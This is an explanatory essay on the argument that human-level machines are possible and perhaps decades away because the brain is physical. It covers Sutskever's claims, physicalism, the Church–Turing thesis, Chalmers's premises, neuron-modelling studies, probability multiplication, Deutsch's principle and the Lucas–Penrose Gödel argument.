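# The argument that human-level machines are decades away because the brain is a physical system

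## What the argument says and the ideas it uses

A common argument for expecting machines with human-level intelligence is that the brain is a physical system, and a computer can in principle do what a physical system does. Computing power keeps growing, so on this argument machines will match human cognition, probably within decades. Alan Turing predicted a date for thinking machines as early as 1950, and philosophers, engineers and forecasters have argued along these lines ever since, usually without writing out every step.

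Ilya Sutskever gave a very short version of the argument on 6 June 2025, when he received an honorary doctorate from the University of Toronto, where he had studied. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until 2024. The university's *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development* lists among his work AlexNet, the 2012 program that changed image recognition. He told the graduates that AI would one day do everything people can do. In the extract that Shimabukuro (2025) published, he summarizes his reason in one sentence: "the brain is a biological computer", so a digital computer should be able to do the same things.

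Sutskever was much less definite about the date. He said AI would improve "slowly but surely, or maybe not so slowly", and The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* gives his range as three, five, maybe ten years. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he gave a range of 5 to 20 years for a slightly different target, a system that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people. He still took human beings as proof that such learning is possible, so a change in that premise doesn't explain the change in his dates.

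### Possible, eventual, within decades

Sutskever's sentence can support three different claims, and people often slide from one to another.

The most modest claim is that human-level machines are possible, meaning that no law of nature rules them out. The brain serves as an existence proof, a known example showing that a thing can be done. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, calls the brain the only existence proof of general intelligence known so far in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, his conversation with James Manyika (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). Strictly, though, the brain proves only that some physical system can be generally intelligent. Concluding that a digital computer can be requires a further step.

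The claim that people will eventually build a human-level machine is stronger than the claim that one is possible. A tunnel under the Atlantic may be physically possible, for example, but perhaps nobody will ever dig one. The stronger claim also assumes that research continues, that somebody finds a workable method, and that war, law or loss of interest doesn't stop the work first. These are assumptions about people, and neuroscience provides little evidence for or against them.

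The claim that human-level machines will arrive within decades is the only part of the argument that needs facts about the growth of computing. Suppose matching the brain takes a thousand times more computing power than a laboratory can now afford. If affordable computing power doubles every two years, the laboratory will have enough in twenty years, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. If the doubling time is ten years, it will take a century, although the brain is equally physical in both cases.

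The Foundation for American Innovation's *Why AGI is closer than you think*, for example, moves from the claim that AGI is possible to an estimate of when it will arrive. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for a machine with the full breadth of human intelligence.) The essay begins with the brain as an existence proof and concludes that AGI is "probable within 15 years". That conclusion depends mostly on two further premises, that the main barrier is scale rather than new designs and that the brain works on the same principles as deep learning. In deep learning, a large network of simple units adjusts its connections from examples. Both premises may be true, but neither follows from the brain's being physical. Hassabis starts from the same existence proof and regards it as an open question whether scaling up present models will be enough.

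### Physical and computable

Physicalism is the view that everything about the mind depends on physical things and processes. The philosopher David Lewis illustrated this kind of dependence with an image made of dots, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) reproduces. The image may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and no two images could differ in symmetry without differing in a dot somewhere. Physicalists hold that minds depend on matter in the same way, so two worlds alike in every physical detail would be alike in every thought.

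According to the entry on physicalism in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a major reason for accepting this is an argument about causes. Any event that has a cause has a physical cause. A person's arm goes up because muscles contract, and the muscles contract because nerves fire. But the arm also goes up because the person wants to ask a question. If that wish really is a cause of the movement, it must be physical too.

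Physicalism in general allows the same thought to occur in different materials. Some versions were stricter and identified each type of mental state with a type of brain state. These versions had difficulty because creatures with very different biology seem able to share a mental state, and perhaps AI systems could too. Anyone who argues from brains to computers must either accept the more permissive version or make claims only about what machines do, not about their mental states.

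The same entry calls physicalism near-universal in cognitive science and philosophy, which looks like an overstatement for philosophy. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 52% accept or lean towards physicalism about the mind, against 32% for non-physicalism. This disagreement has limited bearing on the argument because most of it is about consciousness. A philosopher can hold that experience is not physical while granting that physics accounts for every word a person speaks, and that view gives no reason to doubt that a machine could say the same words. The philosophers who do have reason to reject the argument are dualists who think that a non-physical mind steers the body.

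The other idea is computability. A process is computable if a step-by-step procedure, of the kind a digital computer follows, could work it out to any desired accuracy given enough time and memory. Logicians call such a procedure an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for this informal notion. The method has a finite number of exact instructions, it reaches its result in a finite number of steps, a person could in principle carry it out with pencil and paper, and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity. The last condition is loose because it leaves open what counts as insight. In 1936 Turing replaced the informal notion with an exact one by describing an abstract machine, now called a Turing machine, which he argued could carry out every effective method. The logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent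 proposal, which is why the claim is called the Church–Turing thesis.

The number π is computable because a program can produce its digits one after another indefinitely. Most real numbers are not computable, because there are too few programs. All possible programs can be numbered first, second, third and so on, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are vastly more real numbers than counting numbers. A computer can also approximate the behavior of a physical system, such as a planet in orbit. It uses the planet's present position and speed to calculate where it will be a minute later, then repeats the calculation from there. Shorter steps bring the answer closer to the true path.

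Whether everything in nature is like the orbit in this respect is a separate question. The physical Church–Turing thesis says that a computer can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. This is a much stronger claim than anything in the 1936 papers, which dealt with what a human clerk could calculate by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some claims now made under the old name are "at best very distant relatives" of the original. It is therefore a mistake to cite Turing's thesis as proof that the brain must be computable. It would be a similar mistake to rely on a remark by Hassabis, who describes the brain as a biological approximation to a Turing machine and infers that it could in theory learn anything computable. The argument needs the converse, that whatever the brain does is computable.

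Nor does computable mean practical. There is a simple procedure for testing whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true in every case: list all combinations of true and false for its variables and check each one. With 100 variables the list has about 10³⁰ rows. A machine checking a billion billion rows a second would be at it for some 40,000 years. (Cleverer methods deal with many such formulas quickly, but nobody is known to have one that is quick for all of them.)

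### Neurons and operations

A neuron is a cell that passes on electrical signals, and a human brain has roughly 86 billion of them. Each neuron combines signals from others. When its voltage crosses a threshold, it fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, which travels down its output fibre to junctions called synapses. There the spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage, usually by releasing a chemical. A single neuron can have thousands of synapses, so the brain has roughly a hundred trillion or more, and learning consists at least partly in changes to their strength. Artificial neural networks use a much simpler version of this process. They multiply each input by a number that stands for the strength of a connection, then add up the results. How much they leave out is unresolved. Sutskever conceded to Patel that neurons may do more computing than people suppose,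 and that this could make human-like learning harder to reproduce.

The usual unit for comparing brains with computers is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.5. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Writers on AI often confuse the two, which differ in the same way as litres and litres per second.

Estimates of the brain's computing power are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. An estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is four orders of magnitude, or ten thousand times, larger than one of 10¹³. If computing power doubles every two years, it gains an order of magnitude in under seven years, so this disagreement shifts the predicted date by about 27 years. As long as steady exponential growth continues, even enormous uncertainty about the brain leads to only moderate uncertainty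 about the date.

Running compute is the number of operations per second needed to operate a system. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. For example, using invented round figures, a system might need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run and 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A single machine delivering 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could run it in real time but would take more than 300 years to train it. Ten thousand such machines could train it in under twelve days and then run ten thousand copies at once. An estimate of the brain's processing rate is thus, at best, an estimate of running compute, and training compute can't be worked out from it alone.

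Algorithmic progress also matters. It means improving methods so that they reach the same result with less computation. Effective compute is the available computation multiplied by the gain from that progress. If a laboratory triples its computing power and its researchers find a way to train equally good systems with a third of the operations, its effective compute rises ninefold.

### Human-level performance and consciousness

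From here on, "human-level AI" means a machine that performs cognitive tasks at least as well as an average human, judged by what it does. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, define AGI as matching or exceeding human cognitive abilities across any task, and add that academics have not agreed on what would qualify. Hassabis requires AGI to have all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, including those of the greatest scientists. He suggests training a system only on what people knew by 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The average human would fail that test, so a machine could meet the average-human standard well before Hassabis would call it AGI. Two forecasters may therefore give dates many years apart only because they define the term differently.

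None of these standards requires the machine to be conscious. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees the sky, she seems to learn what it is like to see blue. Whether or not this thought experiment refutes physicalism, it gives no reason to think that a machine could not tell blue from green or write a good textbook on optics.

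Philosophers are divided on machine consciousness. When the PhilPapers survey asked which groups have some conscious members, 39% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems, and 27% rejected or leaned against it. Only 3% favoured including the AI systems of 2020. Someone in the 27% can consistently expect machines to outperform people at every kind of office work. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network researcher who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, treated consciousness and ability as distinct in a 2025 lecture. Kalvapalle (2025), in *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*, lists whether AI has subjective experience and whether it could outsmart humans as separate questions.

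### Why people use the argument, and why others distrust it

People can follow the argument without knowing how AI works, so it suits a hall full of graduates. Its conclusion also doesn't depend on any particular technique succeeding. Sutskever told Patel that what laboratories were then doing would "go some distance and then peter out". He said nobody yet knew how to build the thing that mattered, but he remained confident that somebody would work it out.

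Critics dislike the argument for the same reason. The brain was just as physical in 1850, when a forecast of human-level machines within ten years would have been absurd. The Decoder remarked that Sutskever had relied on intuition rather than technical detail in Toronto. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, more harshly complains that people like him sometimes engage in "seat-of-the-pants theorizing". This complaint is a much stronger objection to a predicted date than to the claim that human-level machines are possible, which shouldn't depend on the state of engineering in a given year.

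Forecasters now have direct evidence about the speed of progress, which the brain argument never provided. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how many people revised their timelines in November 2026 in response to a report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The brain is still a reason to think that progress need not stop short of the human level.

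The first step in checking the argument is to write out its premises so they can be tested, as the philosopher David Chalmers has done in a formal version. The next is to ask whether a physical brain must be computable, and whether human-level cognition might be computable but still too hard to compute or learn in practice. The third is to estimate how much computing power would match the brain and to review how forecasts based on hardware alone have turned out. The hardware would also need software, which engineers might get by copying a brain, repeating evolution or training a system. For training, some forecasters rely on biological anchors, which are quantities taken from biology and used to guess how much computation human-level AI would need. One objection to check is that the argument proves too much, meaning that reasoning of the same form would establish conclusions known to be false.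 The last step is to look at what machines that already have brain-scale computing power can and cannot do.

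## Writing out the premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He was writing about the "singularity", a rapid rise in machine intelligence that might begin once machines can design better machines. Human-level machines would have to come first, and he gave two arguments for expecting them. He used "AI" to mean machine intelligence of at least human level, and for these arguments he judged that level only by behavior.

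### The emulation argument

Chalmers's main argument goes through whole brain emulation. Lightly reworded, it runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate that machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, unless a defeater intervenes, there will be AI before long.

A machine, in this sense, is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Chalmers thinks every other organ of the body fits that description and sees no good reason to exempt the brain. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for the kind in which a non-physical mind acts on the brain. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

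Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behavior. Chalmers gives two reasons for thinking people will manage this. The first is that a simulation can follow microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and a close enough simulation of those processes emulates any machine made of them. By itself, this supports only the claim that emulation is possible, since simulating a brain particle by particle might take more computing power than anyone could ever build. The claim that it will happen "before long" depends on the second reason, which is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines and he sees no limit to their progress. This extrapolates from the history of science and is much less secure than the claim about physics.

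The step from emulation to AI is nearly true by definition, because an emulated brain would behave roughly as a person does, and AI is defined here by behavior. John Searle's objection that such a system might have no mind therefore does not affect this step. J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose doubt that a computer could do what people do. Chalmers replies briefly that AI need not be an ordinary computer.

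A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers has in mind disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. For example, a nuclear war could destroy the necessary industry, or governments could forbid the research. He doesn't define a defeater as anything that prevents AI, because his conclusion would then be the nearly empty claim that AI will arrive unless something stops it. He concedes in a footnote that the boundary is still blurred. Suppose an emulation would cost more than the whole world produces in a year. The argument survives if that shortage of resources counts as a defeater, but if it means that people never had the capacity, the premise about emulation is false.

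Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries, to be more conservative than writers who expected such machines within decades. He did not derive his own forecast from the argument he formalized. He wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within the next three decades, or by 2040, but he put the probability of its arriving before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". Writing two years before AlexNet, he thought the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

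*The Singularity: A Reply*, in which Chalmers answered 26 commentaries, shows the gap between argument and forecast even more clearly. One commentator had objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers replied that by 2100 people would probably be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allowed another century for any remaining internal structure and overall architecture, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these estimates were not science. Anyone who cites the emulation argument to support a date in the 2040s is claiming far more for it than he did.

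The reply also gives some idea of why formal premises are useful. Chalmers counted about seven wholehearted sceptics among the commentators, only three of whom engaged with his arguments in detail. Of the other four, three feared that AI would lack something important (understanding, a body or a culture) but didn't say which premise this would make false. The fourth, Igor Aleksander, argued that existing AI was still far from the goal, and that designing a machine more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge.

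Chalmers's other argument replaces the brain with the process that made it:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.

The conclusion and the exception for defeaters are the same as before. Evolution had no foresight and people have some, so people should in principle be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster. To make the reasoning clearer, Chalmers suggests adding to both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". In the reply, he gives this argument a secondary role, partly because commentators had stressed the possibility that human intelligence arose through extraordinary luck.

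### Ten layers in a tenth of a second

In a 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, Sutskever made the narrower argument that an artificial network with ten layers could do whatever a person can do in a tenth of a second. A layer is a group of artificial neurons that compute at the same time and pass their results to the next group, so ten layers perform ten steps in sequence.

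Sutskever had given the arithmetic in January 2015, in the guest post *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, or about ten times in a tenth of a second. In that time the brain can therefore carry out only about ten steps in a row, however many neurons take part in each. People can recognize a face that quickly, so a large ten-layer network should be able to recognize one too. Sutskever granted that the network might have to be huge, but he argued that it wouldn't have to be exponentially large, since the brain isn't.

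Sutskever told David Beyer in an interview the same year that the argument was not new and that he had seen a paper on it from the early 1980s. He applied it there only to perception, such as vision and speech recognition. That restriction is sensible, because someone who works on a geometry problem for an hour has time for 360,000 successive firings at the same rate. Running a network repeatedly on its own results gives it more steps, but then a single pass through ten layers is no longer enough.

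Even for perception, the argument shows at most that some setting of the network's connections would work, and somebody still has to find that setting. Sutskever's 2015 post gives the example of the parity problem, which is to say whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. A modest network with the right connections can solve it for 31 digits as well as for 29, but Sutskever managed to train networks on 25 and 29 digits and never on 31. He added that he was reporting his own failure, not claiming that it couldn't be done.

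The usual objection is that an artificial neuron isn't equivalent to a biological one, so ten steps of one kind may not match ten of the other. Sutskever acknowledged in 2015 that biological neurons might be much more powerful than artificial ones, or much less, and he called his conclusion a plausible hypothesis, not a scientific fact.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, took a detailed computer model of one cell from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and trained artificial networks to predict its output from its input, millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) reports that the cell was a rat's and that most of the successful networks had about 1,000 artificial neurons. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors,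 molecules on the cell's branches that make its response to several inputs differ from the sum of its responses to each. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

It would be a mistake to conclude from this that Sutskever's ten layers should be 50 to 80. London told Quanta Magazine that the relation between the number of layers and complexity isn't obvious, and that one extremely wide layer might eventually be enough. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out that the experiment compares one model with another, so real neurons could be even more complex.

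Later work has shown that the answer depends heavily on the type of network used to imitate the cell. The 2021 networks needed about 10 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, to predict the cell's spikes well. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated cell with about 53,000, and with about 8,000 in a variant that groups neighboring inputs into branches. Their model has internal memories that fade over time, as a real neuron's voltage does. The earlier networks lacked these memories, and most of their parameters were apparently needed to compensate. But Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, review evidence that models of human cells are harder to imitate than models of rat cells, at every network depth tried.

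Whether more complicated artificial neurons would make better AI is a separate question. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) trained networks on two tasks, adding spoken digits and predicting the text of Wikipedia one character at a time. With a fixed number of parameters, moderately complex neurons did best. When they quadrupled the number of parameters on the Wikipedia task, the best network had twice as many neurons (1,024 instead of 512), and each neuron was more complex. But adding neurons without making them more complex also improved performance, so using more neurons can at least partly make up for using simpler ones.

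The objection therefore refutes the ten-layer figure and any forecast that equates one artificial neuron with one biological neuron. It doesn't show that every network of practical size would fail. An error in the number of artificial neurons needed to match one biological neuron would still shift the date in any forecast based on hardware.

### Six premises for "within decades"

Neither Chalmers's premises nor Sutskever's arithmetic leads to human-level machines within decades. An argument that does needs a deadline, because "decades" is too vague to be wrong. With 2056 as the deadline, thirty years from now, six premises are enough:

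1. The brain is a physical system.
2. What a physical brain does in cognition is computable.
3. The computation is practical, meaning that it doesn't take more computing power than people could ever build and pay for.
4. Hardware reaches the necessary level by 2056.
5. Somebody finds the necessary software by 2056.
6. Nothing stops the work first.

Chalmers's premise about emulation combines computability, practicality, hardware and software in one clause. His conclusion also makes an exception for defeaters. The version here includes their absence as a premise, so that the conclusion can be a prediction without exceptions.

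The prediction doesn't follow without all six premises. If the brain isn't wholly physical, facts about computing physical systems may not cover what people do. If the brain is physical but uses some process that no program can follow, faster computers won't help. A computable process could still be like the table with 10³⁰ rows, which is easy to describe but impossible to run in practice. If the computation is practical, hardware could still improve so slowly that the machines don't arrive until 2150. The machines could also arrive on time without suitable software, which was Chalmers's worry in 2010. Finally, engineers could have everything they need in 2050, but a treaty could forbid them to switch it on.

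The conclusion could be true even if one of the premises is false. Chalmers notes that people might be able to emulate a non-physical process too, and that engineers might build a device that uses a non-computable one. A machine might also reach the human level by a method that needs far fewer resources than the brain's, even if matching the brain is impractical. The conclusion is therefore at least as probable as all six premises holding together.

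### Multiplying the probabilities

The table assigns each premise a probability of being true if all the premises above it are true. These figures only illustrate the method and do not come from any survey or forecast.

| Premise | Illustrative probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The brain is physical | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Its cognitive performance is computable | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| The computation is practical | 0.90 | 0.84 |
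| Hardware is sufficient by 2056 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Software is found by 2056 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Nothing stops the work | 0.90 | 0.41 |

Someone with these opinions thinks each premise is more likely true than false, but gives them only a 41% chance of all being true. Further evidence would matter more for the software premise than for the two philosophical ones. Becoming certain of both philosophical premises would raise the result only to 44%, while raising the software premise from 60% to 90% would raise it to 61%.

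The easiest mistake is to treat linked premises as independent. Hardware and software are linked because researchers find new methods by running experiments, and cheap computing lets them run more. Suppose, with new invented figures, that sufficient hardware has a 0.5 chance of arriving by the deadline, and that the chance of finding the software is 0.8 with that hardware and 0.2 without it. The overall chance of finding the software is then 0.5, the average of the two. Multiplying this by the 0.5 for hardware gives a 0.25 chance of getting both, but the correct figure is 0.5 times 0.8, or 0.40.

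Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this the main part of what he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is an August 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Trump passed the first four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Each success had been evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver supposed, so the later stages should have looked easier. Yudkowsky thinks people rarely adjust enough for this when they only imagine the earlier successes. He adds that people prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages; even twelve premises at 0.9 each multiply to 0.28.

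Yudkowsky had attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate of cryonics' chances of success as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and he wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. He has a point, since multiplying the probabilities gives the correct result whenever the probabilities themselves are correct.

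In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the method to AI, multiplying ten conditional probabilities, from 16% to 95%, to get 0.4%. Their target is much harder to reach than human-level AI, because the machines must do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Three of the ten steps are cheap robots, running costs below $25 an hour and an enormous expansion of chip production, and their probabilities multiply to about 0.04. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten factors is almost bound to give a low answer. They also warn against neglecting links between steps and overlooking parallel paths, and say they did neither.

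Their estimate shows that links between premises can lower the result as well as raise it. They argue that war and regulation become more likely as AGI approaches, because rival states feel threatened and workers fear for their jobs, and they give a 70% chance of escaping each. A probability of 0.9 for "nothing stops the work" may therefore be too high if it is based on the politics of an ordinary year. Lowering it to 0.7 reduces the illustrative product from 0.41 to 0.32.

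The other common error is to forget that the software can come by several routes. Chalmers lists emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming, and doubts only the last. The software premise is true if any route succeeds, but a reader who takes it to mean "somebody will copy a brain by 2056" might give it 0.1, which lowers the whole product to 0.07. Suppose copying a brain has a 0.1 chance, repeating evolution 0.1 and training a system 0.5. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.4, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.6, the figure in the table. The routes probably aren't independent, since a shortage of money or talent would hurt all of them at once. If they tend to fail together, the right figure lies between 0.5, the chance of the best single route, and 0.6.

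## Whether a physical brain must be computable

The New Atlantis ran a post criticizing reports that IBM had simulated a cat's brain, and a physicist objected in the comments. He asked whether the author accepted that brains are physical and follow physical law. If they do, he argued, a digital computer with enough power could simulate one. The author replied that he considered the question open.

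The physicist had left out a premise, since logic alone doesn't guarantee that everything physical is computable. Random motion is a simple counterexample. A pollen grain in water jitters as molecules hit it, and mathematicians model its path as a continuous random curve. *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* cites a proof that in this model the grain's position after half a second, or at any other rational time, is almost certainly a number that no program can produce. Nearly all real numbers are uncomputable, so a random choice nearly always lands on one.

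This counterexample barely weakens the argument about brains. A computer can't reproduce one grain's exact path, but it can generate paths that jitter in the same way, to any accuracy wanted. The physical Church–Turing thesis, read in this sense, supplies the argument's missing premise, that a computer can simulate any physical process. If that premise is true and thinking is a physical process, then a computer can simulate thinking.

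The argument could work without the full thesis. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) points out that each physical theory has its own version of the thesis, and that some versions may be true and others false. For example, the thesis could fail inside a black hole and still hold for every neuron. To refute the premise, a critic has to show that something uncomputable affects human cognition, which is much harder than showing that brains are unlike computers.

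### Deutsch's principle

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, gave the thesis its best-known form. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed as a principle of physics that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could really exist. In such a computer, only a finite part moves at each step, the motion depends only on a finite part, and a finite rule specifies the motion. A simulation is perfect if no experiment could distinguish its results from those of the real system, even statistically.

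An ordinary Turing machine fails this test in classical physics, because a system such as a pendulum can start from a continuous range of angles, while a Turing machine has only as many possible inputs as there are counting numbers. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, which uses quantum states as its memory. He argued that it could perfectly simulate any realistic system with a finite-dimensional state space, roughly one with a finite number of distinguishable states. He thought real systems are finite in this way because black hole physics suggests that a region with surface area *A* has at most exp(*Ac*³/4*ħG*) such states. For a sphere ten centimetres in radius, large enough to hold a brain, the exponent is about 10⁶⁸.

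Deutsch found that his quantum computer calculates exactly the same functions of whole numbers as Turing's machine, so a brain that relied on quantum computation would still be computable. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) notes that a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, but with an exponential increase in time. Writing out the general state of 300 two-state particles takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If thinking depended on large-scale quantum computation, simulating the brain on ordinary chips might never be practical.

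Deutsch acknowledged that his principle could be false. He saw no *a priori* reason why physical laws should respect the limits of algorithms, and he described the kind of physics that would violate the principle. His example uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved that no program can solve it for every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, making the prediction wrong.

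Deutsch, however, found no contradiction in supposing that a well-tested physical theory implied that a certain device could always determine correctly, within a minute, whether a program will stop. The theory would be refuted if an ordinary computer ran a program that the device had classified as endless and the program stopped. A constant of nature whose digits encoded the answers would also break the principle. *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis* describes how increasingly accurate measurements of such a constant would serve as an oracle, a source of answers that no program can compute.

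But measurements alone could never prove that a constant is uncomputable, because they yield only finitely many digits, and for any finite list of digits there is a program that prints it. What a person says and does in a lifetime is also finite, so some program could reproduce that too. Deutsch answers that evidence for such a device would have to come through a theory. People trust a pocket calculator because they believe the physics behind its design, not because they have checked all its sums.

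Nobody has found physics of this kind. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) notes that several theoretical devices could compute things a Turing machine can't, but nobody has shown that any of them is physically possible. It cites the Church–Turing thesis as the reason, which is circular if the thesis is what one is trying to establish. The better evidence is that well-tested theories haven't led to such a device. In 1985 Deutsch wrote that the question "must remain open" until physicists understood the universe better.

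Deutsch was more confident in a 2012 Aeon essay, which the Oxford Martin School posted in abridged form. He wrote that AGI "must be possible" because the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. His earlier wording is safer, since physicists still have no established theory of quantum gravity. The essay gives no date for AGI. Deutsch thought the field had made no progress in six decades and needed a new philosophical idea about how people create explanations, though he said a single idea might be enough.

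### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, believes that the brain works by physical processes, some of which are uncomputable. He bases this on a theorem of logic that the philosopher J. R. Lucas had used for a similar purpose in 1961.

A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system" for any formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic. If the system is consistent, it can't prove that sentence, so the sentence is true.

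The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains how Lucas argued from this to the conclusion that minds are not machines. In outline:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic has fixed assumptions and fixed operations, so it corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can't produce it.
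3. A human being can see that the sentence is true.
4. Therefore the human being is not that machine.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. Lucas offered the argument as a way to refute any particular machine proposed as a model of the mind.

The standard reply is that people can't take the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel proved in his second theorem that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if human reasoning is such a system, people can't prove that it is consistent. Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before Lucas published his argument. People may well know that school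 arithmetic is consistent, but Lucas's argument requires them to know that the system describing their own minds is consistent.

Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes, not policies. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, yet people who contradict themselves don't go on to believe everything, and they usually give up a contradiction when they notice it. He also suggested that people have to assume that they are consistent in order to think at all. But an unavoidable assumption can still be false, and a contradiction may be too hard for anyone to notice. Paul Benacerraf separately objected that the system describing a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could ever write down its Gödel sentence.

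C. H. Whiteley replied in 1962 by giving Lucas a similar problem, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everybody else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. This hardly shows that everybody else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

Penrose's first book on the subject, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), used an argument close to Lucas's. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he tried to derive a contradiction from the idea that he himself might be a machine:

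1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it establishes only truths. F is therefore sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ can't prove that sentence.
5. But if I am F, then F′ captures my reasoning too, so it can prove whatever I can. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

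Chalmers considers the second step the weakest. He has argued that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself, and if he is right, the contradiction in the last step is no evidence against F. The history of mathematics also gives some reason to doubt the second step, since nobody exposed the error in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color theorem until 1890. Penrose replies that such errors are correctable and that his argument concerns only truths that mathematicians find "unassailable". The computer scientist Drew McDermott finds this too vague. Mathematicians also have to use their own fallible judgment to decide which truths are unassailable, so the distinction doesn't give them the knowledge of their own soundness that Penrose's argument needs.

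Gödel himself concluded, more cautiously, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, and his theorem doesn't show which is true.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) challenges the argument by denying that machines have the blind spot. It concedes that a system of arithmetic can't prove the sentence logicians normally use to express its consistency. But it argues that this sentence demands too much, and that arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a sense closer to what the mathematician David Hilbert wanted. This reply depends on a disputable view of what consistency means, whereas the standard reply to Lucas and Penrose does not.

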